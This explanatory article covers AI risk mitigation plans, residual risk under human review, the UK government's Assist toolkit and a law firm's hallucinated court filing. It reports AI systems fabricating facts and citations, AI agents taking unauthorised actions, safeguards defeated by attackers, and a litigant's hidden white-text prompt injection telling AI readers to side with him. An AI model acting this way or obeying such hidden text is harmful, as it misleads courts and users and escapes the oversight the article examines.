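# Mitigation plans for AI risks: which measures address which failures

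## What can go wrong, what organisations can do, and how a plan connects them

An AI risk mitigation plan lists the ways an AI system could cause harm and, for each one, the steps an organisation will take to make that harm less likely or less severe. Companies, hospitals and government departments write such plans; the UK government has one for its AI assistant, Assist. Each step is called a mitigation, or a measure. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a ...".

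By that definition, a step that doesn't reduce the risk is not a mitigation, however sensible it looks. A plan therefore rests on claims about cause and effect, for example that a training course or a blocked permission will make a particular failure rarer. How plausible such a claim is depends heavily on the failure.

### Five failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or the people using it, can go wrong.

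Hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from the text before it, and likely text can be entirely wrong and still read well. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely said that a real Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The invented citations that lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell failed to catch are another example.

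Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is a human error that does harm only when the output is also wrong. The news site CNET published AI-written articles and told readers that a human editor had fact-checked them before publication, but it later issued corrections to more than half of them. By CNET's account, then, the errors got past human review, though outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to automation bias and how much to haste.

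Deception by AI-made content covers phishing messages, cloned voices and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person). In these cases, the AI system works as its user, the attacker, intends. The targeted organisation, which may not use AI at all, has no model to fix, restrict or switch off, so it can only change how its staff and systems handle incoming messages.

A hiring or lending system makes biased recommendations when its scores disadvantage one group of people for reasons unrelated to the job or the loan. A reviewer who reads one file at a time will rarely notice this, because a single rejection looks like a judgement call. The bias shows only when someone compares a few thousand rejections.

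AI agents carry out actions such as running commands or sending payments, whereas a chatbot only writes text for somebody to read. An autonomy failure occurs when an agent takes a harmful or unauthorised action by itself. It differs from hallucination mainly in how much time people have to catch the error. A false citation does nothing until somebody files it, so a person has hours or days to check it. An agent with access to a live database can do damage the moment it produces a wrong output. A measure that relies on somebody reading the output can't prevent that damage unless the system waits for the review before acting.

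### Preventing, detecting, correcting

Preventive measures stop a failure from occurring. Detective measures find it after it occurs, ideally before anyone has acted on it. Corrective measures limit or repair the harm.

Air Canada's website chatbot, another of the cases that Popchanovska and colleagues trace, wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline could have prevented this by limiting the chatbot to linking to the fare rules. It could have detected the error by having staff check a sample of conversations against those rules every week, and corrected it by paying the man the difference. Air Canada said it would update the chatbot but did not grant the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812.

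The same measure can both prevent and detect errors. Awareness training, for example, teaches staff about AI's limits and risks so that they notice and handle errors. It helps prevent errors when it persuades a lawyer not to ask a chatbot for case law, and helps detect them when it prompts her to look up a case the chatbot cited. An organisation needs to know which effect it wants, because the two are tested differently. It could test prevention by counting how often staff use the tool for the wrong task, and detection by planting errors and counting how many of them staff catch.

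Measures also differ in how much they rely on people's behaviour. Administrative measures, such as policies, courses and sign-offs, depend on people following them. Engineered safeguards are built into the system and work without anyone paying attention, for example by withholding a permission from an agent. Structured human review is administrative, but it is stricter than a general request to check the output because it specifies who checks what, against which source, and what power they have to stop it. People who work on factory and hospital safety have long treated this reliance on behaviour as the most important feature of a measure.

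### Why training ranks low

The best-known version of their view comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by dropping a toxic chemical from the process.
2. Substitution swaps it for something safer, such as plant-based printing inks for solvent-based ones.
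3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. Training is here, along with job rotation and rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment means gloves, respirators and the like.

The levels are in this order because the top three work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A trained worker may be less reliable at the end of a double shift than at the start, while a ventilation hood works equally well throughout. CDC adds that the best engineering controls need minimal action from users and prevent users from interfering with them.

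For AI, elimination means deciding not to release or use a system. Substitution might mean replacing a chatbot that paraphrases a document with a search tool that returns the original. A blocked permission is an engineering control, while courses and sign-offs are administrative controls. Protective equipment has no close counterpart. CDC classes limiting access to hazardous areas as an administrative control, which is right for a rule that a worker can ignore. But software can enforce the same limit, which makes it an engineering control.

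Hospitals use a version with three levels. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy* (2019), a tool for teams that investigate accidents to patients, classes actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. For example, if a patient slides off a chair in the shower, the stronger action is to provide a shower chair with straps, the intermediate one is to add staff for patients at risk of falling, and the weaker one is to retrain the nurses in the showering procedure. The institute considers training often necessary but unlikely to be enough on its own, and tells teams to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for every cause.

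The institute drew on the work of NCPS, the patient-safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. NCPS describes stronger actions as those that do not rely on an individual's memory or vigilance. ISMP, a medication-safety organisation, called education "predictably disappointing" in the title of a 2020 article. Investigators still mostly recommend weaker actions. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a scoping review of local health care incident investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations might count as strong.

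The evidence for the ranking is weaker than its popularity suggests. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, point out that such hierarchies rank controls by presumed effectiveness and come from industries with different hazards. They used the NIOSH levels to sort 42 controls that clinical teams in four NHS hospitals had planned, and classified 35 as administrative, six as engineering and one as substitution. The administrative category, which the hierarchy treats as weak, included controls as different as a trolley of sepsis equipment, a pharmacist on the ward and a training course. Training alone can range from a lecture to an immersive group simulation. Liberati and colleagues think a control's fit with the hazard matters more than its rank. If people cause a hazard because they don't know a procedure, for example,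 teaching them may well do more than a barrier would. However, the study did not measure whether any of the 42 controls worked, so it questions the basis for the ranking without testing its accuracy.

Evidence on hospital falls comes closer to a test. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (Fray, Jun and Hignett, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which educating patients and staff reduced falls, while chair alarms, bed alarms and wearable sensors brought no significant reduction. A bed alarm still depends on a nurse hearing it and arriving in time, so this is not a clear win for training over technology. That dependence is presumably why the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists audible alarms under "warnings", in the same group as training. Fray and colleagues keep the hierarchy as their framework.

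This reading supports much of the ranking but makes it harder to apply to AI. Software that flags a doubtful answer and pop-ups that ask the user to approve an agent's next step look like engineering, but like a bed alarm, they work only if someone pays attention. Other AI safeguards require nothing from the user but can still fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, reported that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Unlike a steel machine guard, a model's trained habit of refusing sometimes gives way to clever phrasing, so it should rank below never giving the model the relevant permission. The hierarchy offers a reasonable first guess about an AI measure, which then needs checking against the particular failure.

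### What a review leaves behind

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. The arithmetic below uses illustrative rates to give a rough sense of this risk for human review.

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Coverage, *c*, is the share of outputs that actually reach a reviewer. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the errors in front of the reviewer that the reviewer catches. If errors are spread evenly, the reviewer sees 50 × *c* of them and catches 50 × *c* × *d*, which leaves

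50 × (1 − *c* × *d*).

If *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.6, 45 of the 50 errors reach the reviewer, who catches 27 and misses 18. With the 5 that nobody reviewed, 23 errors go out, almost half the total, even though the reviewer reads nearly everything and catches most of the errors in it.

A second reviewer might read the same 900 outputs with the same detection rate. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, she catches 60% of the 18 that the first reviewer missed. That leaves 7.2, plus the 5 outside the review, for a total of 12.2. If she has the same blind spots, she catches the same 27 errors and misses the same 18, so the total stays at 23 despite the cost of a second review. Real pairs of reviewers presumably fall between these two cases. The result depends on her detection rate for the errors the first reviewer missed, which may be far below her overall rate.

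| Arrangement | Errors left, of 50 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, *c* = 0.9, *d* = 0.6 | 23 |
| Second reviewer, independent misses | 12.2 |
| Second reviewer who catches 20% of what the first missed | 19.4 |
| Second reviewer, same blind spots | 23 |
| One reviewer, coverage raised to 1 | 20 |
| One reviewer, detection rate raised to 0.7 | 18.5 |
| One reviewer, half as many errors to begin with | 11.5 |

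Hospital safety staff already make a similar distinction. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* places redundancy in the middle group and double checks in the weakest. Examples from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement suggest why. If two nurses each calculate a high-risk dose independently, a difference between their answers reveals an error. A nurse who looks over a colleague's calculation starts from the colleague's answer. People who review AI drafts usually start from the machine's answer in the same way, and automation bias will push two reviewers towards it.

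AI developers can practise defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through. Bengio and colleagues draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are each safeguard's weaknesses. Several layers work much better than one as long as they don't all have the same weaknesses.

The lower rows of the table show where other measures would act. A course that raises the reviewer's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.7 would help him catch four or five more errors, but would not affect the five that bypass review. Halving the errors at source works slightly better than adding an independent second reviewer, provided the first one stays alert. If he relaxes because he sees fewer errors, and his detection rate drops to 0.3, about 18 errors remain and more than half of the gain is lost.

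The formula overstates how well most reviews work, because it assumes that the unreviewed tenth has no more errors than its share. If staff skip the check when they are in a hurry, that tenth might contain 20 of the 50 errors, and 32 would get through. The formula also ignores how much harm each error does, so a misspelt name counts as much as an invented court case.

Review suits some failures and not others. For biased recommendations, the detection rate *d* may be close to zero even with diligent reviewers, because a single file seldom contains the evidence. For an agent that acts immediately, coverage *c* is zero, so all 50 errors remain whatever the value of *d*, and training reviewers to detect more errors would not help.

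### Lists of measures, and lists that name the failure

An organisation writing a plan can draw on existing measures. Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and elsewhere, collected 831 of them from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, supplied 203. The team grouped the measures from four documents by theme, tested the grouping on further documents, and revised it over three rounds. The resulting taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories. Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, account for 295 measures, governance and oversight for 248, transparency and accountability for 171, and technical and security controls for only 101. The remaining 16 measures, including "safety culture", did not fit any category.

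The counts show what framework writers choose to write about. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they interact. Staff training hardly appears. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public project page, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives examples for every subcategory, but the only one that involves training people is crisis simulation, listed under board oversight.

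For a planner, the bigger gap is the missing link between measures and failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tried sorting measures by the risk they address, but settled on sorting them by the stage of a system's life and by whether they target the technology or human behaviour, because that scheme accommodated more of the measures. Seven of the 13 frameworks match measures to risks explicitly, two do so by implication and four not at all. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the project's first account of the work, explains that the team wants a full mapping because an organisation worried about misinformation will probably need different measures from one worried about a model's dangerous capabilities.

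The researchers also encountered an AI failure in their own work. Partway through the project, they discovered that the AI assistants they were using to extract measures from the frameworks had missed some, merged others and occasionally made one up. They then checked the database against the source documents by hand. This was structured human review under favourable conditions, because the reviewers covered everything, had a fixed source to compare against and could remove false entries. It still took considerable effort, and people ended up doing the extraction.

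Google's *Controls*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is a shorter list that links each control to the risks it addresses and to the party who can implement it, either the creators of models or the organisations that use them. Three controls written specifically for agents address autonomy failures, which Google calls "Rogue Actions". Agent Permissions applies the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the tools and actions that its task requires. Agent User Control requires the agent to get the user's approval before it alters the user's data or acts on the user's behalf. Agent Observability means logging what the agent does so that people can audit it. The organisation that uses the agent is responsible for implementing all three.

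Permissions, user approval and logs share a row in the mapping, but they are not interchangeable. Permissions prevent the action outright. Approval prevents it only if the user reads the request before clicking. A log helps detect the action but doesn't prevent it, and somebody may read the log only after the damage is done.

Google lists the risks for staff policies and education as "All" and for user education as "Will vary". Red teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system) and incident response are also marked "All". A planner can't tell from "All" which failure should become rarer after a training course, so no result could show the entry to be wrong. SAIF is a security framework, so its risks include data poisoning and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through its input, but not automation bias or unfair hiring scores. Of the five failure modes above,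 only autonomy failure clearly fits. Google does ask organisations to inventory, measure and monitor their residual risk, which many lists of good practice don't do.

### What organisations reportedly do after a failure

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what people did after an AI system had failed. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, including 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list every explicit step that anyone took in response. It returned nothing for 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault removed nine more. The same model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

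That list is the AI Risk Response Taxonomy. It consists of the 23 MIT subcategories and nine that the researchers added because the articles repeatedly described responses that didn't clearly fit MIT's scheme, such as lawsuits, compensation, product withdrawal and outright denial. One of the nine is training and support for people.

| Response | Share of classified entries, lowest to highest of the three databases |
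|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can count in several rows, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not report how often training and a restriction, or training and a lawsuit, followed the same incident. The figures therefore don't show whether organisations use training alongside stronger measures or in place of them. The training label also covers media literacy programmes, victim counselling and new moderators. One example is the chatbot company Character.AI hiring safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The share of incidents followed by AI training for employees must therefore be lower than the table suggests.

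The labelling is fairly reliable. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that two raters share divided by the number that either of them used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, 0.76 between the model and one of them, and 0.81 between the model and the other. The people and the model all worked from the subcategories' names without definitions, so the scores show that they interpreted the names similarly. In a separate check on 100 articles, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 86.7% of the extracted statements faithful to the source. Individual entries can still be mislabelled. For example, one record about the Norwegian man has a restriction label only because its article mentions that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool.

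The figures don't show which responses worked, as Popchanovska and colleagues say explicitly. Courts and regulators act in public, while engineers usually fix a model in private, so the news often covers lawsuits and rarely mentions retraining a model. Journalists also report promises in the same language as completed actions. CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, and by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

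Another limit of incident databases, which better labelling would not fix, is that they record only failures. When a blocked permission stops an agent from deleting a database, no journalist reports it and no entry appears, so the measures that prevent the most incidents may appear least often in the data. The lower figure for training is not evidence against training, because a course that worked would also have kept incidents out of the data.

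The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* give hospitals two kinds of measure. A process measure confirms that staff carried out an action, and an outcome measure determines whether the action was effective. A news report that a company has announced an AI course is weak evidence that the course took place and no evidence that it helped. To find out whether it helped, somebody has to check later whether the same failure happened again, a task that Popchanovska and colleagues leave to future work.

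## The UK government's risk plan for its AI assistant

Assist is a chatbot for the UK government's press officers, campaign planners and other communications staff, who commonly use it to summarise documents and write first drafts. A Cabinet Office team built it and began a pilot in November 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's public record of the tool, about 6,500 people had access by October 2025, when it ran on a Claude model from Anthropic.

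Government Communications, the professional body for these staff, published its risk plan in June 2025 as *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*. Hidden risks are unintended consequences of ordinary use that go unnoticed until they cause an obvious problem. The toolkit compares them to the miscommunication and poor maintenance behind most aviation accidents. The team had few past AI failures to learn from, so it started with invented scenarios. In one, an analyst called Nithya is short of time, so she quickly checks AI-written research for obvious errors and pastes it into a briefing. Colleagues cite the briefing before anyone discovers it is wrong.

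### The case against relying on the usual safeguards

Government Communications thinks organisations rely too heavily on three approaches to AI safety. One is technical guardrails, which can stop a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon but don't prevent a manager from cutting his team because he overestimates what the chatbot can do.

A human in the loop, a person who checks the AI's output, may lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge it. In another scenario, a recruiter called Sarah has to check an AI tool's scores for job applications. She finds each score and its short rationale plausible and changes nothing, so her check does not correct any bias in the scores.

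Terms of use make users promise to check outputs or accept responsibility for them. The toolkit calls this the "may contain nuts" approach and says it is unlikely to work alone, because few people read such warnings and those who do may forget them.

Government Communications considers all three approaches useful but insufficient, and Assist uses all of them. Assist's terms of service make users responsible for how they use its outputs, and Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) tells them to check facts against official sources every time.

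Part of the toolkit's evidence against relying on human reviewers is a study of American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The toolkit claims that 90% of human overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations introduced more bias. The study it cites, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The toolkit therefore mistakes a share of judges for a share of overrides, and a measure of accuracy for a measure of bias.

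The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants released with the rate expected if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

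Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. By comparing judges, the researchers could estimate how often defendants would have offended or missed court if everyone had been released. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than random choice, and 10% did better than the algorithm.

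In a separate analysis of racial bias, about a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. This suggests that most judges were no fairer than the algorithm, so the toolkit's claim has some basis, but the 90% figure is not evidence for it.

The corrected finding still shows that human oversight can make decisions worse. It also raises doubts about the toolkit's remedy of giving reviewers relevant expertise, adequate time and the authority to object. These judges had full authority and training in the scoring system, and more experienced judges did no better. The judges may have lacked time, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the others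 to do the same, but they did not test this.

The comparison with Assist is limited because a judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court the way a press officer can look up a statistic in a draft.

### Six categories of risk

The toolkit sorts hidden risks into six categories and suggests measures for each. The table gives one failure per category.

| Category | Example of a failure | Measures suggested |
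|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | An analyst puts false AI-written research in a briefing | Test the tool against people on specific tasks; tell teams which tasks need most checking; train all staff in AI literacy |
| Task-tool mismatch | Staff use the tool for something it does badly | Improve it at that task; direct users to a better tool; explain its limits |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Staff fear for their jobs and avoid the tool | Explain how roles will change; provide a safe way to raise concerns; offer new skills |
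| Workflow and organisational challenges | AI takes the easy tasks and leaves staff worn out by the hard ones | Involve staff in development; have the tool do the tasks they like least |
| Ethics | A recruiter accepts biased scores | Monitor outcomes for discrimination; compare AI-assisted decisions with human-only ones |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | A chatbot replaces a call centre and serves callers worse | Consult the people affected; keep a human in the loop where one is crucial |

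Most of these measures plausibly fit their failures, but one of the workflow measures, automating the tasks that staff like least, could cause the failure it is meant to prevent. In the toolkit's example of an exhausted employee, Marco enjoys having less admin until he realises that emails and data entry had given him a rest from harder work. If his employer had asked which tasks he least wanted to do, he would probably have named the admin.

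Training recurs throughout the plan, as AI literacy under quality assurance, upskilling under perceptions and prompt-writing lessons under workflow. The measures for task-tool mismatch also include telling staff what the tool is bad at. Training suits some of these failures better than others. A course on the tool's limits may well keep staff from giving it unsuitable tasks. But Nithya already knew enough to look for mistakes and ran out of time, and lessons in writing prompts would do little for Marco's exhaustion. Even after a course, Sarah would struggle to spot bias one application at a time, a problem that experiments on biased recommendations have examined directly.

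### From a long list to a fortnightly meeting

Government Communications describes how the Assist team followed the five steps of the toolkit's process. In the first step, the team formed a working group that included engineers, data scientists, behavioural scientists and human resources specialists.

The second step was to list possible risks. The team surveyed and interviewed users, read random samples of anonymised prompts and asked how each use might go wrong. For example, many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team asked whether Assist did those tasks well and whether it could be improved. This produced over 100 hypothetical risks, or over 90 according to the companion guide, Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025).

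In the third step, workshop participants ranked the risks by likelihood and severity and cut the list to 33 priorities. The team acknowledges that likelihood and severity are hard to predict, and it kept revising its estimates.

The fourth step was to decide how to monitor and reduce each risk. Every category got an owner. An AI engineer and a behavioural scientist shared quality assurance, because a false statement in a finished document involves both a tool that wrote it and a person who let it through. The team then matched measures to particular risks:

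- New users might doubt that Assist was useful to them, so launch messages gave examples for different kinds of team.
- Users might give it unsuitable tasks, so the compulsory course compares it to an enhanced form of predictive text, which should make them wary of using it for maths.
- Managers might fit it badly into their teams' work, so they got their own sessions on its uses and limits.

The toolkit lists six groups of measures for Assist. Three are forms of training, including webinars and sessions for senior leaders. The others are ready-made prompts, research into unequal uptake and a communications strategy. The toolkit says effective reviewers need expertise, time and authority, but these measures mostly build expertise. The sessions for leaders might persuade some managers to allow more time for checking, but none of the measures guarantees it.

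Assist also has safeguards in the software. It can search GOV.UK, and users can switch on a feature that retrieves passages from a small library of approved documents before it answers. The library is mostly guidance on how to communicate, so it is better suited to making a draft follow house practice than to correcting a wrong figure for hospital waiting times, for example. The system also withholds access until a user has completed the compulsory training, though what users do after the course still depends on them.

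The last step is a 45-minute risk review every fortnight. Covering all 33 priorities would leave less than a minute and a half for each, so the team asks members to report anything they have noticed. The team has dropped some risks because they did not seem to materialise, which is reasonable only if somebody would have noticed if they had. The monitoring it describes includes login rates, surveys about use and attitudes, and software that sorts prompts by type and looks for misuse. These can reveal low uptake or an unsuitable task, but they could all miss a false sentence in a draft, since the prompt that produced it may be sensible.

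### What the reported results measure

Government Communications reported results for Assist as of May 2025 in the companion guide:

- 70% of government communicators had completed the onboarding training.
- More than half had used Assist, and over 30% of users logged in weekly.
- Completion of the training had risen by 180%.
- Users' confidence in using AI at work had improved by 23%.
- The team had "de-risked" more than 50 uses of the tool.

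None of these figures shows that errors fell. The last one counts uses for which the team had put measures in place, whether or not those measures worked. The 180% rise compares the week before a reminder email with the week after it, a comparison the team calls crude. The guide's introduction also claims a "70% adoption rate", which matches the share who had finished the training and is hard to reconcile with the figure of just over half who had used the tool.

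The other official documents don't fill the gap. The Cabinet Office's record says that users save around three hours a week on average and 98% find Assist useful. It refers readers to Anthropic's document about Claude for the model's performance. An assessment panel passed the tool on all 14 points of the government's Service Standard in April 2025, but its report, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*, gives no accuracy figure. The panel suggested a long-term content designer, who could also judge the quality of what Assist writes. When Assist won a national award that autumn, the Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) reported 6,500 users, which is the number of people with access.

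The plan treats low uptake as a risk, so adoption figures are relevant to that part of it. They are a poor guide to quality assurance, and some of the other figures could improve while errors increased. Users save more time if they skip the fact-check, and greater confidence might mean that people have learned to use Assist well or that they trust it too much.

The published results don't report how much of the assistant's output users check, or what share of the errors in it they catch. Errors may be rare, but these results can't establish that. The team could have run a better test, since it ran a randomised trial to compare emails inviting people to sign up. It could have had a random half of new users practise finding planted errors, then counted the false statements left in drafts that each group considered finished.

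### The government's later toolkit

In September 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a broader guide for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. It has nine categories of risk, including security, legal compliance, fairness and people's ability to contest a decision. It focuses more than the Assist plan on how the system performs, and less on staff morale and workload.

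Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiply the two numbers and compare the result with the level of risk their organisation will accept. This makes it easier to compare priorities, but the scores are rough. A 50–80% chance of losing £10,000 to £50,000 scores 8 (4 × 2), and so does a 5–20% chance of losing £200,000 to £1 million (2 × 4). At the midpoints of those ranges, the expected losses are £19,500 and £75,000, an almost fourfold difference.

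DSIT also suggests treatments for common risks. The seven for poor accuracy or performance include tests against defined limits, alerts when live results differ from earlier tests, procedures for switching the system off, and training users to detect errors. The Assist toolkit recommends monitoring performance, but its examples don't include a threshold for turning the tool off.

DSIT's only suggested treatment for hallucinations is a policy that end users should check AI-generated content for accuracy. It classes this as "transference", which it defines as shifting liability and responsibility to the third parties best placed to manage a risk. Government Communications had pointed out 15 months earlier that users may not have time to find errors, even if they are responsible for them. DSIT describes its list as illustrative, and a sensible team would also use some of the treatments for poor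 accuracy, since a hallucination is one kind of inaccuracy.

DSIT's scoring method could help with the main gap in the Assist plan. DSIT advises teams to estimate likelihood partly through experiments before a full launch. To score the risk that a false statement from Assist reaches the public, a team would have to find out how often Assist's drafts contain false statements and how often users catch them.

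## Trained lawyers and invented citations at Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, already required its lawyers to check whatever an AI tool gave them, which is the kind of policy DSIT suggests for hallucinations. In April 2026 the firm still filed a motion (a formal request to a court) containing hallucinated material, and opposing lawyers found the errors.

The case concerns the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman US prosecutors accuse of running an investment fraud from forced-labour compounds. A court in the British Virgin Islands had put liquidators in charge of 30 companies linked to the group. The liquidators hired Sullivan & Cromwell to ask a US bankruptcy court for emergency protection of the companies' assets, and the firm filed the motion on 9 April. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, learned of the errors a week later, on a Thursday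 evening. The next day he called the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, to thank it for raising the matter, and on Saturday he wrote to the judge.

### A course that described the failure in advance

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described its safeguards. Lawyers must complete two training modules before getting access to generative AI, and the firm tracks completion. In the course, the firm repeatedly warns lawyers about invented citations, misread authorities and inaccurate quotations, and covers what happened in earlier cases. It tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual requires independent checking. Separately from its AI rules, the firm has a review process for legal citations, which should catch false ones whatever their source.

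Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" in preparing the motion, and that the citation review had missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed to be at least partly human.

On paper, this is a strong version of awareness training because it was compulsory, named the failure, and came with a written duty to check. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely cause if the person who used the AI had taken the course, but they may not have. The firm can withhold its own tools from untrained staff, but it can't stop them from using a chatbot on their phones. It was not clear which tool produced the errors, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says*.

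The only hard barrier Dietderich described kept lawyers from opening the firm's AI tools before they had completed the training, much as civil servants can't open Assist before finishing its course. He described no equivalent barrier to keep an unchecked brief from going to the court.

A schedule attached to the letter corrects 42 paragraphs, half in the motion and half in five other documents, where the firm doesn't believe AI caused the errors. Many of the errors are trivial, such as a wrong capital letter, but some affected the argument. The motion quoted a bankruptcy decision, *Soundview Elite*, on the risk that assets would disappear. The firm corrected the volume and page numbers and replaced the quotation with a paraphrase. The motion also claimed that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court grant relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The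 firm deleted that claim, which the companies opposing the motion had already disputed on the grounds that the Code contains no such provision.

Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. He did not mention the AI errors or impose a penalty for them. He cited *Soundview Elite* at pages given in the correction, so the case was real and useful to the liquidators even though the original motion had misquoted it. This may be partly why the error survived review, since a reviewer who knew the law would have found the passage believable.

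The firm filed a corrected motion with the changes marked, rechecked its other filings in the case and began reviewing what had gone wrong. It told the court that it was considering whether to improve its training and review processes, but named no specific change. It kept the client, and on 11 June the court recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, as the firm announced in *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

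### Where the check may have broken

Dietderich's account is compatible with several breakdowns. He admits to one of them, that somebody used AI and did not verify the output. More training seems a weak remedy, because the rule was already clear. The firm would do better to make skipped checks visible, for example by asking the drafter to attach the relevant page of every source.

It is harder to tell what happened in the citation review. Perhaps nobody reviewed the final text, which would be zero coverage in the residual-risk arithmetic. Or a reviewer may have checked only the form of the citations, which an AI system easily gets right. That would be a low detection rate. The schedule lists about ten paragraphs of the motion that cited the wrong page of a source. Probably nobody opened those sources at the cited pages, since anyone who did should have noticed the errors. The team may have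 been short of time because this was an emergency motion, but Dietderich doesn't offer that as an excuse.

A careful review can also fail to help if the wrong version is then filed. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida appeal, a lawyer said he had noticed invented authorities in an AI-written draft, deleted them and made a clean version, but the court received the uncorrected draft. This is the lawyer's own account, and it is convenient for him, but such mistakes do happen.

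A federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals (2025), reported a similar error from his own chambers. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy, and an early draft of the opinion went onto the public docket by mistake. Neals's drafts normally pass through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results his clerks must verify, but this one had skipped them all. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors about three weeks later. Neals has since tightened the review and put his AI policy, which he had previously given to staff verbally, in writing. The written policy might deter the next intern, but it would not stop anyone from uploading the wrong file. The tighter review will help prevent that only if it includes a check at the moment of docketing.

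Dietderich's letter gives no sign that a corrected version of the Sullivan & Cromwell motion existed before Boies Schiller intervened, so a mix-up of files is the least likely explanation in this case.

### Several controls under one name

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Karl Hopkins uses the Florida case to argue that "human review" is more than one control. Hopkins works in the UK public sector and has a background in operational risk and investigations. If told that a supervisor had checked a serious risk, he would want to know what the supervisor was looking for, what information they had and what happened after they approved it. He thinks the phrase covers at least three things: the reviewer can see what matters, has a proper way to verify it, and approves a version that doesn't change before someone uses it.

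His example of a reviewer who can't see what matters is *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*. A man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it instructions for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. If it had been, a clerk could have read every visible word of the filing and still missed the hidden text that the software had read.

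In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, one side filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither made nor certified them. A reviewer would normally treat such a signature as a reason to stop checking. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, compared it with the filed version and found 39 discrepancies. They then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by examining the filed transcripts more closely.

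Checking a citation works only if the source is independent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made hallucinated citations famous, the lawyers responded to doubts about the cases they had cited by giving the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

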